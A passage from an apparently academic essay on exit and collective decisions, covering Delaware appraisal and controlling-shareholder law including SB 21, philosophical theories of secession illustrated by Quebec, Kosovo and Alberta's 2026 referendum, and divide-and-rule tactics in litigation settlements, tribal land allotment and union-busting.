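An equal-price rule protects shareholders without a lawsuit. If shares are worth 100 and a bidder who must pay everyone the same price offers 78, no holder has a reason to sell. Those who refuse will get 78 anyway if the bid succeeds, and will still have shares worth 100 if it fails. Under a rule of this kind in European Union law, whoever acquires control of a listed company must generally offer to buy everyone else's shares at the highest price the buyer recently paid. But such rules make control more expensive to buy, which may prevent some takeovers that would have improved a company.

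### How courts set fair value

To seek appraisal in Delaware, a shareholder must demand it before the vote, not vote for the merger, and keep the shares until the deal closes. The court values the company as a going concern and excludes any value the merger creates. If a company is worth 100 a share alone and 120 as part of the buyer, dissenters are owed 100 a share. The court doesn't apply a discount for holding too small a stake to control the company. Holders of listed shares usually have no appraisal right if they receive other listed shares, on the theory that they can sell the new shares.

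Judges used to rely heavily on forecasts of a company's future cash flows, and each side's experts often produced very different figures. In 2013 Michael Dell and a private equity firm bought out the other shareholders of Dell, the computer maker, for $13.75 a share. The Court of Chancery put the fair value at $17.62. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2017, mainly because the lower court had given no weight to the deal price even though the company had looked for rival buyers.

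Dissenters can even receive less than the shareholders who accepted the merger. Hewlett-Packard paid $24.67 a share for the network company Aruba. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court set the fair value at $19.10 by subtracting from the deal price the savings the buyer expected from combining the two businesses.

A price set by competing buyers bidding their own money is probably better evidence of what shares are worth than an expert's forecast. But if nobody else could realistically bid, relying on the price defeats the purpose of appraisal, which is to check whether the price was fair. A controlling owner who wants to buy out the minority can prevent rival bids by refusing to sell to anyone else. In the two-tier takeover, the second price of 50 shows only how much pressure the bidder could apply.

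### Investors who buy shares in order to sue

Some hedge funds buy shares after a company announces a merger so that they can demand appraisal, a practice called appraisal arbitrage. In 2007 the Court of Chancery allowed this even for shares that a fund had bought too late to vote on the merger.

Critics object that these funds bought shares knowing the terms of the deal, so nobody forced a bad deal on them. Delaware also adds interest to appraisal awards at five percentage points above the Federal Reserve's discount rate, which can make a weak case worth bringing. A buyer who expects to be sued may also offer less and set aside the difference for the lawsuit.

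The defence is that small holders can't afford appraisal, whereas a fund can buy enough shares to make a case worthwhile. Suppose a fund expects to win 100 for each second-step share in the two-tier takeover and pays 90 for it. An ordinary holder then gets 90 instead of 50 without going to court. It matters little that the fund suffered no wrong if its presence protects people who would have. In 2016 Delaware kept the practice legal but let companies stop interest from accruing by paying early, and it barred most very small claims. Funds have also had less to win since the courts began to rely on the deal price.

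### The European cash exit

A company can change its shareholders' rights without merging, by moving to another legal system. Under a 2019 European Union directive, a German company, for example, can convert into a Dutch one and remain the same legal person. Shareholders who vote against the move can sell their shares for adequate cash compensation without having to show that the move was unfair, and can ask a court for more if they think the offer is too low.

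The shareholders who opposed Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas in 2024 had no comparable right and could exit only by selling on the market. A market price may be adequate for a widely traded company, but if investors expect the new state's law to protect them less, the price falls before the dissenters can sell. A cash exit can be based on what the shares were worth before that fall.

### When a controlling owner is on both sides

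A dissenter can get money through appraisal whether or not anyone behaved badly. To challenge the conduct itself, a shareholder has to claim that the directors or the controlling owner breached a duty of loyalty. Courts normally apply the business judgment rule, under which they leave a decision alone unless it has no rational basis. If a controlling owner deals with the company and gets something that the other shareholders don't, the court may instead review the deal for entire fairness.

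The usual test, entire fairness, comes from *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, bought the rest for $21 a share. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal had used UOP's information to calculate that paying up to $24 would still be a good investment for Signal, and UOP's independent directors never saw their study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that entire fairness covers fair price and fair dealing, which includes timing, negotiation and disclosure. It also suggested that an independent committee bargaining for UOP might have changed the result.

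Benefits that all shareholders receive in proportion to their shares don't trigger this review. Pacces explains that in *Sinclair Oil* (1971), the same court let a parent company take large dividends from its subsidiary because the minority received its share of them. But the court reviewed the fairness of the parent's decision to let an affiliate break a contract with the subsidiary. The sale of the building to Ben would also be reviewed for fairness.

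In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court let controlling shareholders who buy out a minority avoid entire fairness review if they make the deal conditional, from the start, on two approvals. An independent committee with the power to reject the deal must approve it, and so must a majority of the minority shareholders in an informed, uncoerced vote. Using only one of these conditions leaves the review in place but shifts the burden of proof to the plaintiffs.

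Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court, in *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2024), applied the requirement to other deals in which a controlling owner gets a special benefit. The internet company IAC held 98.2% of the votes in Match, which runs dating services, and wanted to separate from it. IAC first proposed that Match pay a $2 billion dividend, most of it to IAC, and take on about $1.7 billion of IAC's debt. Match's three-member committee negotiated the dividend down to $850 million and won an extra 2% of the new company for the minority. The plaintiffs argued that this gave the minority a slightly larger share of a much less valuable company.

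One committee member, Thomas McInerney, had been IAC's chief financial officer and had negotiated the main terms with its chief executive. The Court of Chancery accepted that McInerney might not be independent but dismissed the case because the other two members were independent. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that every member had to be independent. This seems right if the committee is supposed to reproduce arm's-length bargaining, since an unrelated company wouldn't choose the other side's former chief financial officer to negotiate for it.

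### Senate Bill 21

In March 2025, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (SB 21) undid much of *Match*. A controlling owner who buys out the minority still needs both approvals to avoid fairness review, but either one is enough for other deals.

SB 21 also made each approval easier to get. The *Match* deal required a majority of all shares owned by unaffiliated holders, while SB 21 requires only a majority of the votes they cast. If they own 1,000 shares and vote 600 of them, 301 votes are enough instead of 501. A committee needs only two directors whom the board has judged disinterested. Courts must presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board finds that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, and nomination by the controlling owner is not enough to rebut this presumption. Someone with less than a third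 of the votes counts as a controlling owner only if they have the right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board. SB 21 also lets shareholders inspect fewer company records, which makes it harder to find facts that would rebut the presumption.

Under these rules, *Match* would probably have ended differently. The Court of Chancery had found the minority's vote fully informed, and that vote alone could have protected the deal regardless of McInerney's loyalties.

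Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* reports that Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, challenged both SB 21 and the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling owner. Rutledge argued that SB 21 took away the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to do justice in such cases. He also objected that the law applied to deals made before it passed, unless a lawsuit was under way by February 17, 2025.

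In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear Rutledge's claim, "albeit subject to a review framework he finds unfavorable" (quoted in Jenkins, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). On the second argument, the Supreme Court doubted that a shareholder has a property right in the old standard of review. It would have upheld the law even if such a right existed, because the legislature had a reasonable economic purpose (Neff, Gerber and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*). The court confirmed that the legislature may set the standard of review, but did not decide whether the new standard is a good one.

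### Did the new law hurt investors?

Critics of SB 21 think directors chosen by a controlling owner are a poor check on that owner (*The Oxymoron at the Heart of Delaware's Make-Elon-Happy Legislation*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Defenders reply that *Match* let shareholders' lawyers attack too many useful deals. Pacces, who broadly defends SB 21, points to Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, which the Court of Chancery cancelled although the other shareholders had approved it twice. The Delaware Supreme Court later replaced the cancellation with nominal damages. As a compromise, Talley and Bainbridge suggested in *A Proposed Opt-In Feature for Delaware Senate Bill 21* that the new rules apply only to companies that choose them.

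Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, looked at share prices around February 18, 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public. They compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere. The Delaware companies did about 1.4% worse, a loss of roughly $700 billion, whereas *Match* had hardly moved prices. Among the Delaware companies, those in which one voting block exceeded 15% did a further 1.5% worse, and those with two classes of shares, which often give founders extra votes, did 2.3% worse than those with one.

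The economists Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, in *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025), found no significant difference in returns between Delaware companies in the S&P 500 and the rest. But they measured returns over more than five weeks, in which other news could easily hide an effect of 1.4%, and they left out the usual statistical controls. Khoo and Tallarita's study is stronger, but unrelated news in the same few days could still account for part of the gap they found, especially if it hit founder-controlled companies hardest, so the $700 billion is a rough figure.

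Pacces argues that if SB 21 had seriously weakened investor protection, Delaware should have become less attractive to companies about to go public, because investors would pay less for their shares. He also thinks the courts can still catch owners who follow the new procedures only on paper. An early case, *Dodiya v. Franklin* (2026), gives this some support, though it concerned a chief executive's conflict of interest, not a controlling owner's. According to the complaint, the chief executive leaked confidential information to his father's company, which then proposed a merger. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) reports that the board's approval didn't protect the deal at this early stage, because the board may have been grossly negligent in failing to guard against leaks. The shareholders' vote didn't protect it either,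 because the company had told them that the chief executive was walled off from the deal. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* notes that the court still dismissed the claims against the five outside directors, allowing only those against the chief executive and the executive chairman to proceed.

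## When may part of a state secede?

A group that secedes takes territory with it, whereas a dissenting shareholder who leaves a company takes money, and an emigrant takes whatever belongings they can move. Secession ends the state's authority over a region, including its roads, its mines and the residents who wanted to remain part of the state. An individual's right to leave can't justify this, because an emigrant doesn't change who governs their neighbours.

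Some states divide by agreement, as Norway and Sweden did in 1905. It is harder to say when a group may secede over the state's objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* distinguishes two senses of a right to secede. A group has a permission to secede if it does nothing wrong by leaving. It has a claim-right if the state and everyone else also have a duty not to stop it. Theories of secession are mostly about claim-rights, and hardly anyone thinks such a right is absolute, since secession can start a war.

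### Secession as a remedy for injustice

The philosopher Allen Buchanan compares secession to revolution. On this view, a reasonably just state has legitimate authority over all its territory, so a region that simply wants to leave has no right to do so unilaterally. It gains a remedial right if the state seriously wrongs its people and nothing short of secession will help. Buchanan lists three such wrongs:

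- genocide or other large-scale violations of basic human rights
- unjust annexation, such as the Soviet Union's seizure of the Baltic republics
- persistent violation of an agreement that gives the group self-government within the state

The theory plausibly explains how a state can lose land. If a state's claim to territory rests on providing justice to the people who live there, the claim weakens when the state treats them unjustly.

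Critics object that most separatists want a state because they see themselves as a nation, whether or not anyone has wronged them. Buchanan's defenders can reply that the theory covers only unilateral secession, and that nations may still have a strong claim to govern themselves within a larger state. But under the third item on the list, a state that never signs an autonomy agreement can't violate one, so it may be safer from secession than a state that signs one and breaks it.

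Michel Seymour's *Secession as a Remedial Right* (2007) amends the theory to close this gap. Seymour argues that peoples have a primary right to internal self-determination, or self-government within the existing state, and that denying it is an injustice that can justify secession. Buchanan has since considered adding a state's refusal to negotiate about autonomy to his list of injustices that justify secession. Seymour's amendment makes the theory fairer to groups like the Scots or the Catalans, but someone now has to decide which groups are peoples and how much self-government is enough, two questions Buchanan mostly avoided with his original list.

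### Secession by vote

A group can have a primary right to secede without having suffered an injustice. In *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984), Harry Beran derived such a right from consent. He argued that if political authority should rest on consent as far as possible, a state should let a region go when most people there want to leave and the split is morally and practically feasible. People in the region need not share a language, a religion or a history.

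Christopher Wellman gives three conditions for a right to secede. A majority in the region must vote to leave, the region must be able and willing to run a functioning state, and the rest of the old state must still function without it. Wellman starts by asking why any state may rule people who never agreed to its rule. He thinks the only good answer is that states perform necessary functions, such as keeping order and protecting rights. If the region and the rest of the state could each perform these functions separately, the old state doesn't need the region, and the majority's wishes override its claim to the region.

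One difficulty is that people in a democratic region already largely govern themselves through regional and national elections. Even if the old state could manage without the land, it doesn't follow that a majority there may take it, especially from neighbours who also live there and voted to stay.

Another objection is that rich regions could leave poor ones behind. Catalonia is the richest region of Spain, and Spain might find it hard to pay for its welfare state if Catalonia left. Wellman answers by comparing secession to divorce. A wealthy spouse may leave a poorer one but may have to keep supporting them, and a rich region could likewise owe payments after independence. But no court can make a new state pay the way it can make a former spouse pay, which weakens the comparison.

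### Secession by nationhood

Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz, in *National Self-Determination* (1990), limit the right to secede to groups whose shared culture shapes much of their members' lives. They argue that members' self-respect depends partly on how the group fares, and that the group may need to govern itself to do well. Because independence is hard to reverse, they require lasting support for it from an overwhelming majority of the group. They also require the new state to respect the basic interests of everyone living in it.

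David Miller argues that people share wealth more willingly with those they regard as members of their own nation, so a state that coincides with a nation can do more for its poor. Miller concludes that nations have a strong claim to independence, but not a right to it, because other considerations may outweigh the claim.

Both arguments face a difficulty because nearly every state contains several nations, often living in the same towns. If each nation were entitled to its own state, many of them would have a claim to the same land. National solidarity also doesn't reliably make people generous. Privileged people have often appealed to it to resist redistribution, and governments have used it against minorities at home.

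### Who votes, and who may leave next?

Under a vote theory, the result can depend entirely on who gets to vote. Suppose a province has 1 million voters in a country of 10 million. In its north, 280,000 of 400,000 voters want independence, as do 240,000 of 600,000 in its south. In the rest of the country, 900,000 of 9 million would let the province go.

| Who votes | In favour of leaving | Result |
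|---|---|---|
| The north alone | 70% | The north leaves |
| The south alone | 40% | The south stays |
| The whole province | 52% | Both leave |
| The whole country | 14.2% | Both stay |

A further vote can't settle which of these is right, because someone would first have to decide who could vote in it. Provincial borders are convenient because provinces already have a government and an electoral roll, but that hardly justifies making the south follow the north.

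Beran would let a group secede only if it allows regions inside it to secede in turn, so the south could leave the new state and rejoin the old one. This can reduce the number of people who end up in a state they voted against. If the whole province leaves, that number is 480,000. If only the north leaves, it is 360,000, with 120,000 in the north who wanted to stay and 240,000 in the south who wanted to go. Splitting the voters into smaller districts can never increase this number, because the losers in each district are always the smaller side. West Virginia is a precedent. When Virginia seceded from the United States in 1861, many of its western counties refused to follow, and they became a separate state two years later.

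Critics fear that repeated secession would break the world into ever smaller states. Wellman replies that small groups usually can't run a state, so few would qualify. That requirement would stop the process, but it would also deny secession to minorities too small to govern themselves. Nor does it help people who live scattered among the majority, so the north's 120,000 can't secede if they live on the same streets as everyone else.

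The remedial theory handles repeated secession more simply, since a minority in the new state may leave only if the new state wrongs it. But waiting for an injustice can be dangerous. Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia without committing itself to rights for its Serb minority, many of whom remembered massacres of Serbs in the Second World War. Leaders who wanted a Greater Serbia found it easy to mobilise this minority, and a war followed.

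Matthew Lister, in *Self-Determination, Dissent, and the Problem of Population Transfers* (2016), points out that many struggles for self-determination have ended in forced or half-forced movements of people across the new border. No leading theorist of secession favours this, but Lister argues that some of their theories would help create the conditions for it if states widely adopted them. For example, if a territory's future depends on a majority there, one side can win by removing people who would vote the other way. A defender of voting can answer that a group planning expulsions forfeits its right to secede. But the expulsions may come after independence, when it is too late to withhold that right.

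### What each rule encourages

Suppose a rich region pays €10 billion a year more in taxes than it gets back, and independence would cost it €6 billion a year in lost trade and new institutions, so it would gain €4 billion a year by leaving. If it can leave whenever a majority votes to, it can demand that the others cut its net contribution to €6 billion in return for staying. The poorer regions then lose €4 billion a year even if nobody secedes.

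The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, drawing on Hirschman's work on exit and voice, opposed writing a right to secede into constitutions, partly because a minority able to threaten secession would bargain with the threat instead of trying to persuade its fellow citizens. Buchanan replied that a constitution can make leaving difficult without forbidding it, by requiring large majorities and long waiting periods. Ethiopia's constitution allows a referendum on secession only after two-thirds of a nation's own legislative council demands it. A guaranteed way out may also persuade wary members to join a union.

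A right to secede by vote also changes what states do. A region with its own parliament, police and tax office is better prepared for independence, so a government that fears losing the region has a reason to deny it those institutions. Buchanan regards this as a serious fault in primary right theories. But the government also has a reason to treat the region well, and some states have done so. Britain gave Scotland a parliament in 1999 and allowed a referendum on independence in 2014, in which 55% voted to stay.

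The best argument for a remedial rule is that it lets a state keep its territory by behaving justly. But the rule may also give separatists a reason to provoke injustice. The political scientist Alan Kuperman has argued that Albanian rebels in Kosovo attacked Serbian forces in the 1990s partly because they expected the retaliation to bring in Western armies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the better rule depends on the risk of violence. Sweden would have been unreasonable to make Norway prove a grave injustice, since a split threatened nobody. In Yugoslavia, where a split was likely to cause mass killing, a majority vote was not enough to justify one. If secession will probably start a war, outsiders may have no duty not to interfere, and without that duty the group has no claim-right to secede.

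This seems the best way to reconcile the theories, but it has a loophole. A state could extinguish a peaceful region's right to leave by threatening to invade it. Unjustified threats of violence by the state should therefore not count against the region's right to leave, though they may still be a good reason for the region to stay.

### Quebec and Kosovo in court

In 1995 Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could secede unilaterally. In the *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court held that it could not, but that the rest of Canada would have a constitutional duty to negotiate if a clear majority of Quebecers answered a clear question in favour of secession. Neither side could dictate the terms, and the negotiators would have to consider the interests of minorities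 and Aboriginal peoples. The court left it to politicians to decide what counts as clear. Parliament's Clarity Act of 2000 gave that decision to the House of Commons, without naming a percentage.

The court also considered international law, which gives colonies and peoples under foreign domination a right to independence. It said this right might extend to a people whose state denies them any meaningful self-government, as in Seymour's theory. It didn't need to decide this, because Quebecers plainly had self-government and had often led the federal government.

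The Canadian rule lies between the theories. A vote to secede has legal force even if the region has suffered no injustice, as Beran and Wellman would want, but it entitles the region only to negotiations, not to statehood. That gives those who voted to stay, and the rest of the country, some protection against a bare majority.

Kosovo seemed a better test of the remedial theory, because Serbia had taken away its autonomy in 1989 and later expelled ethnic Albanians en masse. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration accorded with international law. In 2010 the court held, by ten votes to four, that the declaration violated no rule, because international law contains no general ban on declaring independence. The Security Council had condemned some earlier declarations, but only because they were connected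 with unlawful force or similarly grave violations.

The court expressly declined to say whether Kosovo had a right to secede or whether international law recognises remedial secession. Its opinion therefore supports separatists less than they sometimes claim. Neither Serbia nor anyone else has a duty to accept Kosovo's independence merely because the law doesn't forbid declaring it.

### Alberta's vote of October 2026

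On 19 October 2026, Alberta, an oil-rich province in western Canada, asked its voters to choose between remaining in Canada and starting the legal process towards a binding referendum on separation. Three-quarters chose to remain, as Lavallee-Koenig (2026), in *Alberta referendum official results*, reported:

| | Remain | Start the process |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta | 1,556,316 (74.9%) | 520,233 (25.1%) |
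| West Yellowhead | 13,846 (59.5%) | 9,409 (40.5%) |
| Lac Ste. Anne–Parkland | 15,512 (58.0%) | 11,244 (42.0%) |
| Drayton Valley–Devon | 14,085 (54.8%) | 11,603 (45.2%) |

Turnout was 70.4%, according to Elections Alberta's *Referendum Official Results* (2026), so about 18% of eligible voters voted to start the process. *Final numbers in* (Farrell, 2026) reports that this turnout was the highest for a provincewide vote since at least 1975.

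These figures would not give Alberta a right to secede under any vote theory. But the district results show how much the outcome depends on which unit's votes are counted. If about 1,250 people in Drayton Valley–Devon had changed sides, the district would have had a majority for starting the process. The requirement that a new state be viable would then be the only reason that 25,000 voters in the middle of a province couldn't pursue secession on their own.

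A remedial theorist would reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Anger over federal energy policy and pandemic restrictions fuelled the movement, and neither is among Buchanan's grounds for secession.

Some of the 25% may have been bargaining. BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026) reports that Jason Kenney, a former premier, put committed separatists at 6 to 8% of Albertans and thought many others wanted to send a message. The current premier, Danielle Smith, promised not to hold another referendum on separation while in office. She told both camps that they had helped to change Canada's direction, and pointed to an energy agreement with the federal government. This fits Sunstein's worry about threats, though it can't show how much the threat contributed to that change.

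### First Nations inside a seceding province

Treaties 6, 7 and 8 cover most of Alberta, and First Nations signed them with the Crown before the province existed. The chief of Loon River First Nation wrote in a letter, "Our treaties bind us to Canada, not Alberta" (quoted in Hamilton 2025). Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation argues in its *Statement of Claim* (SLCN 2026) that a province can't secede without First Nations' consent and that the Clarity Act wrongly fails to require it.

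Mitch Sylvestre, a separatist, tried to start a referendum by petition under Alberta's Citizen Initiative Act, which at the time barred proposals that would contravene Charter or treaty rights. In *Chief Electoral Officer of Alberta v Sylvestre* (Feasby 2025), Justice Colin Feasby held that independence would contravene both. An independent Alberta would not be a party to the treaties, and First Nations would not have to accept it as one. Independence would also put an international border across land where the treaties guarantee them free movement.

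According to OKT Law (2025), which represented Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation in the case, Feasby found that contract law, international law and Cree law all require consent to a change of treaty party. A province may still hold a referendum on independence, and Feasby did not decide whether First Nations have a veto or whether a vote or a negotiated settlement could justify breaching their rights.

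Within days, Alberta removed the bar from the Act and Sylvestre applied again. In May 2026 Justice Shaina Leonard quashed the new petition on three grounds, which *When is a Citizen Initiative Petition a Dead Parrot?* (Bankes, 2026) sets out. The chief electoral officer had misapplied the amended Act and had failed to take Feasby's findings into account, and Alberta had breached its duty to consult the First Nations that brought the case. Leonard thought Alberta had to consult them this early because, once a petition had enough signatures, the Act obliged the government to hold a referendum and carry out the result. The October vote went ahead because the government put its own, softer question on the ballot.

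Alberta is still appealing Leonard's ruling. Smith argues that a petition is only a request for the government to consider a policy, so there is nothing yet to consult about, and that lawsuits could otherwise delay any petition for years (Hunt 2026, *‘We think there were errors made in law’*). The argument about delay has some force, but the first argument is hard to reconcile with Leonard's reading of the Act, under which a successful petition is much more than a request.

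Whether First Nations can block secession altogether is a separate dispute. Josh Dehaas, a lawyer quoted in True North's *Legal experts agree First Nations can’t block Alberta separation* (2025), says they can't, because the Crown is sovereign over the land and acts through the federal and provincial governments, which would negotiate the separation. That may turn out to be the law, but as a moral argument it assumes that two governments can decide between themselves what happens to a treaty with a First Nation.

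Repeated secession could let First Nations stay in Canada while the rest of Alberta left, but a border around each reserve would cut its people off from much of what the treaties protect. Alberta's reserves are scattered, and treaty rights to hunt and travel extend far beyond them. Quebec's Crees prepared for a similar split in 1995. Six days before the province voted, they held their own referendum, and 96.3% chose to stay in Canada, according to Parliament Audit's *When Quebec Tried to Leave Canada, the Crees Voted First* (2026).

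Requiring First Nations' consent would let a small part of the population stop a large majority from leaving, which is a serious drawback if the majority's wish is clear and lasting. But the requirement is easier to defend for First Nations than for an ordinary minority that lost a vote, because they are parties to agreements that helped to create the province. Without their consent, an independent Alberta would begin by breaking those agreements. On a remedial theory, that could give First Nations a stronger grievance against the new state than any the separatists had against Canada.

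## When may outsiders break up a group?

Alberta's separatists wanted to leave a country that most of their neighbours wanted to stay in. Pressure to split a group can also come from outside, from an employer, a court or a government. An outsider with enough power can dissolve the group directly, and a weaker one can often get the same result by turning the members against one another.

### Divide and rule

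In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) analyse the maxim with two games. In a Stag Hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will hunt hare instead, so an outsider may only need to spread doubt. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, members are tempted to betray one another, as households on the collective farms were tempted to shirk, and an outsider can end their cooperation by making betrayal more rewarding.

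Spier and Che (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, show how one defendant can do this to many plaintiffs when a lawsuit has fixed costs. Suppose a flour mill overcharged nine bakers by €10,000 each, before they formed their cooperative. They are sure to win in court, but the case will cost €45,000, which those who sue must share. If all nine sue, each gains €5,000. If five sue, each gains €1,000, and if only four do, each loses €1,250. The mill therefore has to buy off five bakers, and it makes each a different offer that everyone can see:

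| Baker | Most this baker can gain by suing | The mill offers slightly more than |
|---|---|---|
| First | €5,000, if all nine sue | €5,000 |
| Second | €4,375, if the other eight sue | €4,375 |
| Third | €3,571, if the other seven sue | €3,571 |
| Fourth | €2,500, if the other six sue | €2,500 |
| Fifth | €1,000, if the other five sue | €1,000 |
| Sixth to ninth | Nothing: four can't cover the cost | Nothing |

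The first baker accepts because suing can't bring more than €5,000. The second can see that the first will accept, so suing could now bring at most €4,375, and so on down the list. The mill pays about €16,450 to escape claims worth €90,000, and four of the bakers get nothing.

If the nine had already formed a cooperative with sole power to settle the case, the mill would have had to offer it €45,000. A rule requiring equal offers would also protect them, much as an equal-price rule protects shareholders against a two-tier takeover. If the mill offered everyone €3,000, anyone who expected the others to refuse would have no reason to accept. Spier and Che find that plaintiffs do worse when there are more of them and when the offers come one after another. The settlements save legal costs, but they give the defendant less reason to avoid causing harm.

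An outsider can punish as well as pay. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, explain how a ruler can rob a whole country without provoking a revolt. Suppose farmers and miners each produce 10 a year, and the ruler takes 4 from each. Together they could depose the ruler and keep everything. But if the farmers propose this, the ruler will take all 10 from them and give it to the miners for staying loyal. The miners would then have 16 this year and 6 a year afterwards, instead of 10 every year. With δ again for the value today of a payoff of 1 next year, they join the farmers only if:

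10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6

If the miners are less patient than that, the farmers can foresee the betrayal and never propose a revolt. The ruler then never has to carry out the threat, which makes divide and rule hard to detect, because a country where it works perfectly may look like one where nobody objects. The bribe would have come out of the farmers' income, but if the ruler can add 5 from oil or foreign aid, the miners need a δ of at least 0.73.

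### Allotment of tribal land

The Dawes Act of 1887 let the US president divide reservations into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and less for others. The government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it. The government could also buy the leftover "surplus" land and open it to settlers. Many supporters believed that private farms would make Indians prosperous, but they also wanted to end the tribes. In 1901 President Theodore Roosevelt called the Act "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass".

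Indian land shrank by nearly two-thirds, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Tribes lost around 60 million acres as surplus or through other cessions, and most of the rest was individual plots that their owners sold or lost, often for unpaid taxes. Each seller kept the full price of a plot, but the harm of having one more outsider in the middle of the reservation fell on the whole community. As with the mill's offers, each departure gave the remaining members less reason to hold out.

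Requiring consent did little to slow this down. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache required three-quarters of their adult men to approve any further sale of their reservation. When the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf objected that the government had not properly obtained this approval, the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress could override the treaty.

Allotment also failed to meet its own aims. The economic historian Leonard Carlson found that Indians farmed less after it than before. But in 1992 the economists Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck estimated that farm output per acre was 85 to 90% lower on tribal trust land than on fully private reservation land, and 30 to 40% lower on individual plots still in trust. Ownership may not explain the whole gap, because outsiders own much of the private land and probably bought the better plots. Even if full ownership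 makes land more productive, that doesn't show that the original members gained from it.

Plots that stayed in trust caused a different problem, because each owner's heirs inherited shares of the whole plot. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners. The tract earned $1,080 a year, the government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering it, and the owner with the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. The land again had hundreds of owners, but they had no council or voting rule for managing it together.

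### Breaking a union

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector workers in the United States who want to form a union. An employer may argue against the union, but may not threaten workers, spy on them, promise them benefits for voting no, or fire them for organising. Once workers have chosen a union, the employer must bargain with it in good faith. The Act also forbids employers to run unions of their own.

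Several of these tactics work like the ruler's threats and bribes. If a company fires the first worker to hand out union cards and promotes the second, everyone else learns that organizing can get them fired and that stopping can get them promoted.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, examined elections held in 2016 and 2017. Workers or unions charged the employer with breaking the law in 41.5% of them, and in about a fifth they alleged an illegal firing. In the year to September 2024, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, received more than 21,000 charges of all kinds. That total includes charges against unions and disputes unconnected with elections, so it can't be used to update the 41.5%. Charges may overstate how often employers break the law, because they are only accusations, or understate it, because workers who are afraid of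 their employer may never file one.

Researchers have disagreed about how much these campaigns matter. In a 1976 study of 31 elections, Julius Getman, Stephen Goldberg and Jeanne Herman found that most people voted as their earlier attitudes predicted, and concluded that campaigns had little effect. William Dickens reanalysed their data in 1983 and found that company campaigns changed fairly few votes but could still swing many elections, because many were close.

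Employers may fight hardest where the union is strongest, so comparing employers who fight unions with those who don't can mislead. A change of law in British Columbia gives better evidence. In some years a union there could win recognition by collecting enough signed cards. In other years it also had to win a vote, which gave employers time to campaign. Chris Riddell found that when a vote was compulsory, unions' success rate was 19 percentage points lower and management opposition was about twice as effective as when cards were enough.

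Winning an election doesn't guarantee a union a contract. John-Paul Ferguson followed more than 22,000 American organising drives from 1999 to 2004, and only one in seven reached a first contract within a year of certification. Drives that involved a charge against the employer were 30% less likely to reach one. Delay costs employers little, because the Act imposes no fines. A worker fired illegally can get their job back with lost pay, minus whatever they earned elsewhere, but by then the campaign may be long over.

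### The federal bargaining order

On March 27, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that excluded about 40 federal agencies and subdivisions from the law on collective bargaining. A president may do this if an agency has intelligence, investigative or national security work as "a primary function" and bargaining there would be inconsistent with national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2026), presidents since Jimmy Carter have used this power, but the new order appears broader. It covers agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Bureau of Land Management without describing what security work they do. The federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2025) said the order excluded about two-thirds of the federal workforce. A second order in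 August 2025 added more agencies, including the National Weather Service.

The orders left the unions in existence, and employees may still join them, but the excluded agencies no longer have to negotiate with them. In October 2025 the National Treasury Employees Union represented about 160,000 employees, but it told the D.C. Circuit that it was still the legal bargaining agent for only about a third of them (NTEU 2025).

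In a fact sheet, the White House accused some unions of having "declared war on President Trump's agenda" but promised "constructive partnerships" with those that worked with him. This resembles Acemoglu and colleagues' model, in which the ruler punishes whoever organises resistance and rewards the rest. A district court in Washington took the fact sheet as evidence of retaliation. But in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted another court's injunction against the first order (*Am. Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Trump*, 2026). The judges assumed that six unions, which represent roughly 800,000 employees, could make a case of retaliation, but found that Trump would have signed the order anyway because of national security concerns.

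That reasoning concerns the president's motive. The unions' better argument seems to be that the order exceeded the power Congress had given him, and the Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide that question. Judge Owens added in a concurrence that a ruling at this preliminary stage may be a poor guide to the final result. After the court first ruled in February, AFGE, the largest federal union, stressed that its case was still pending in the district court.

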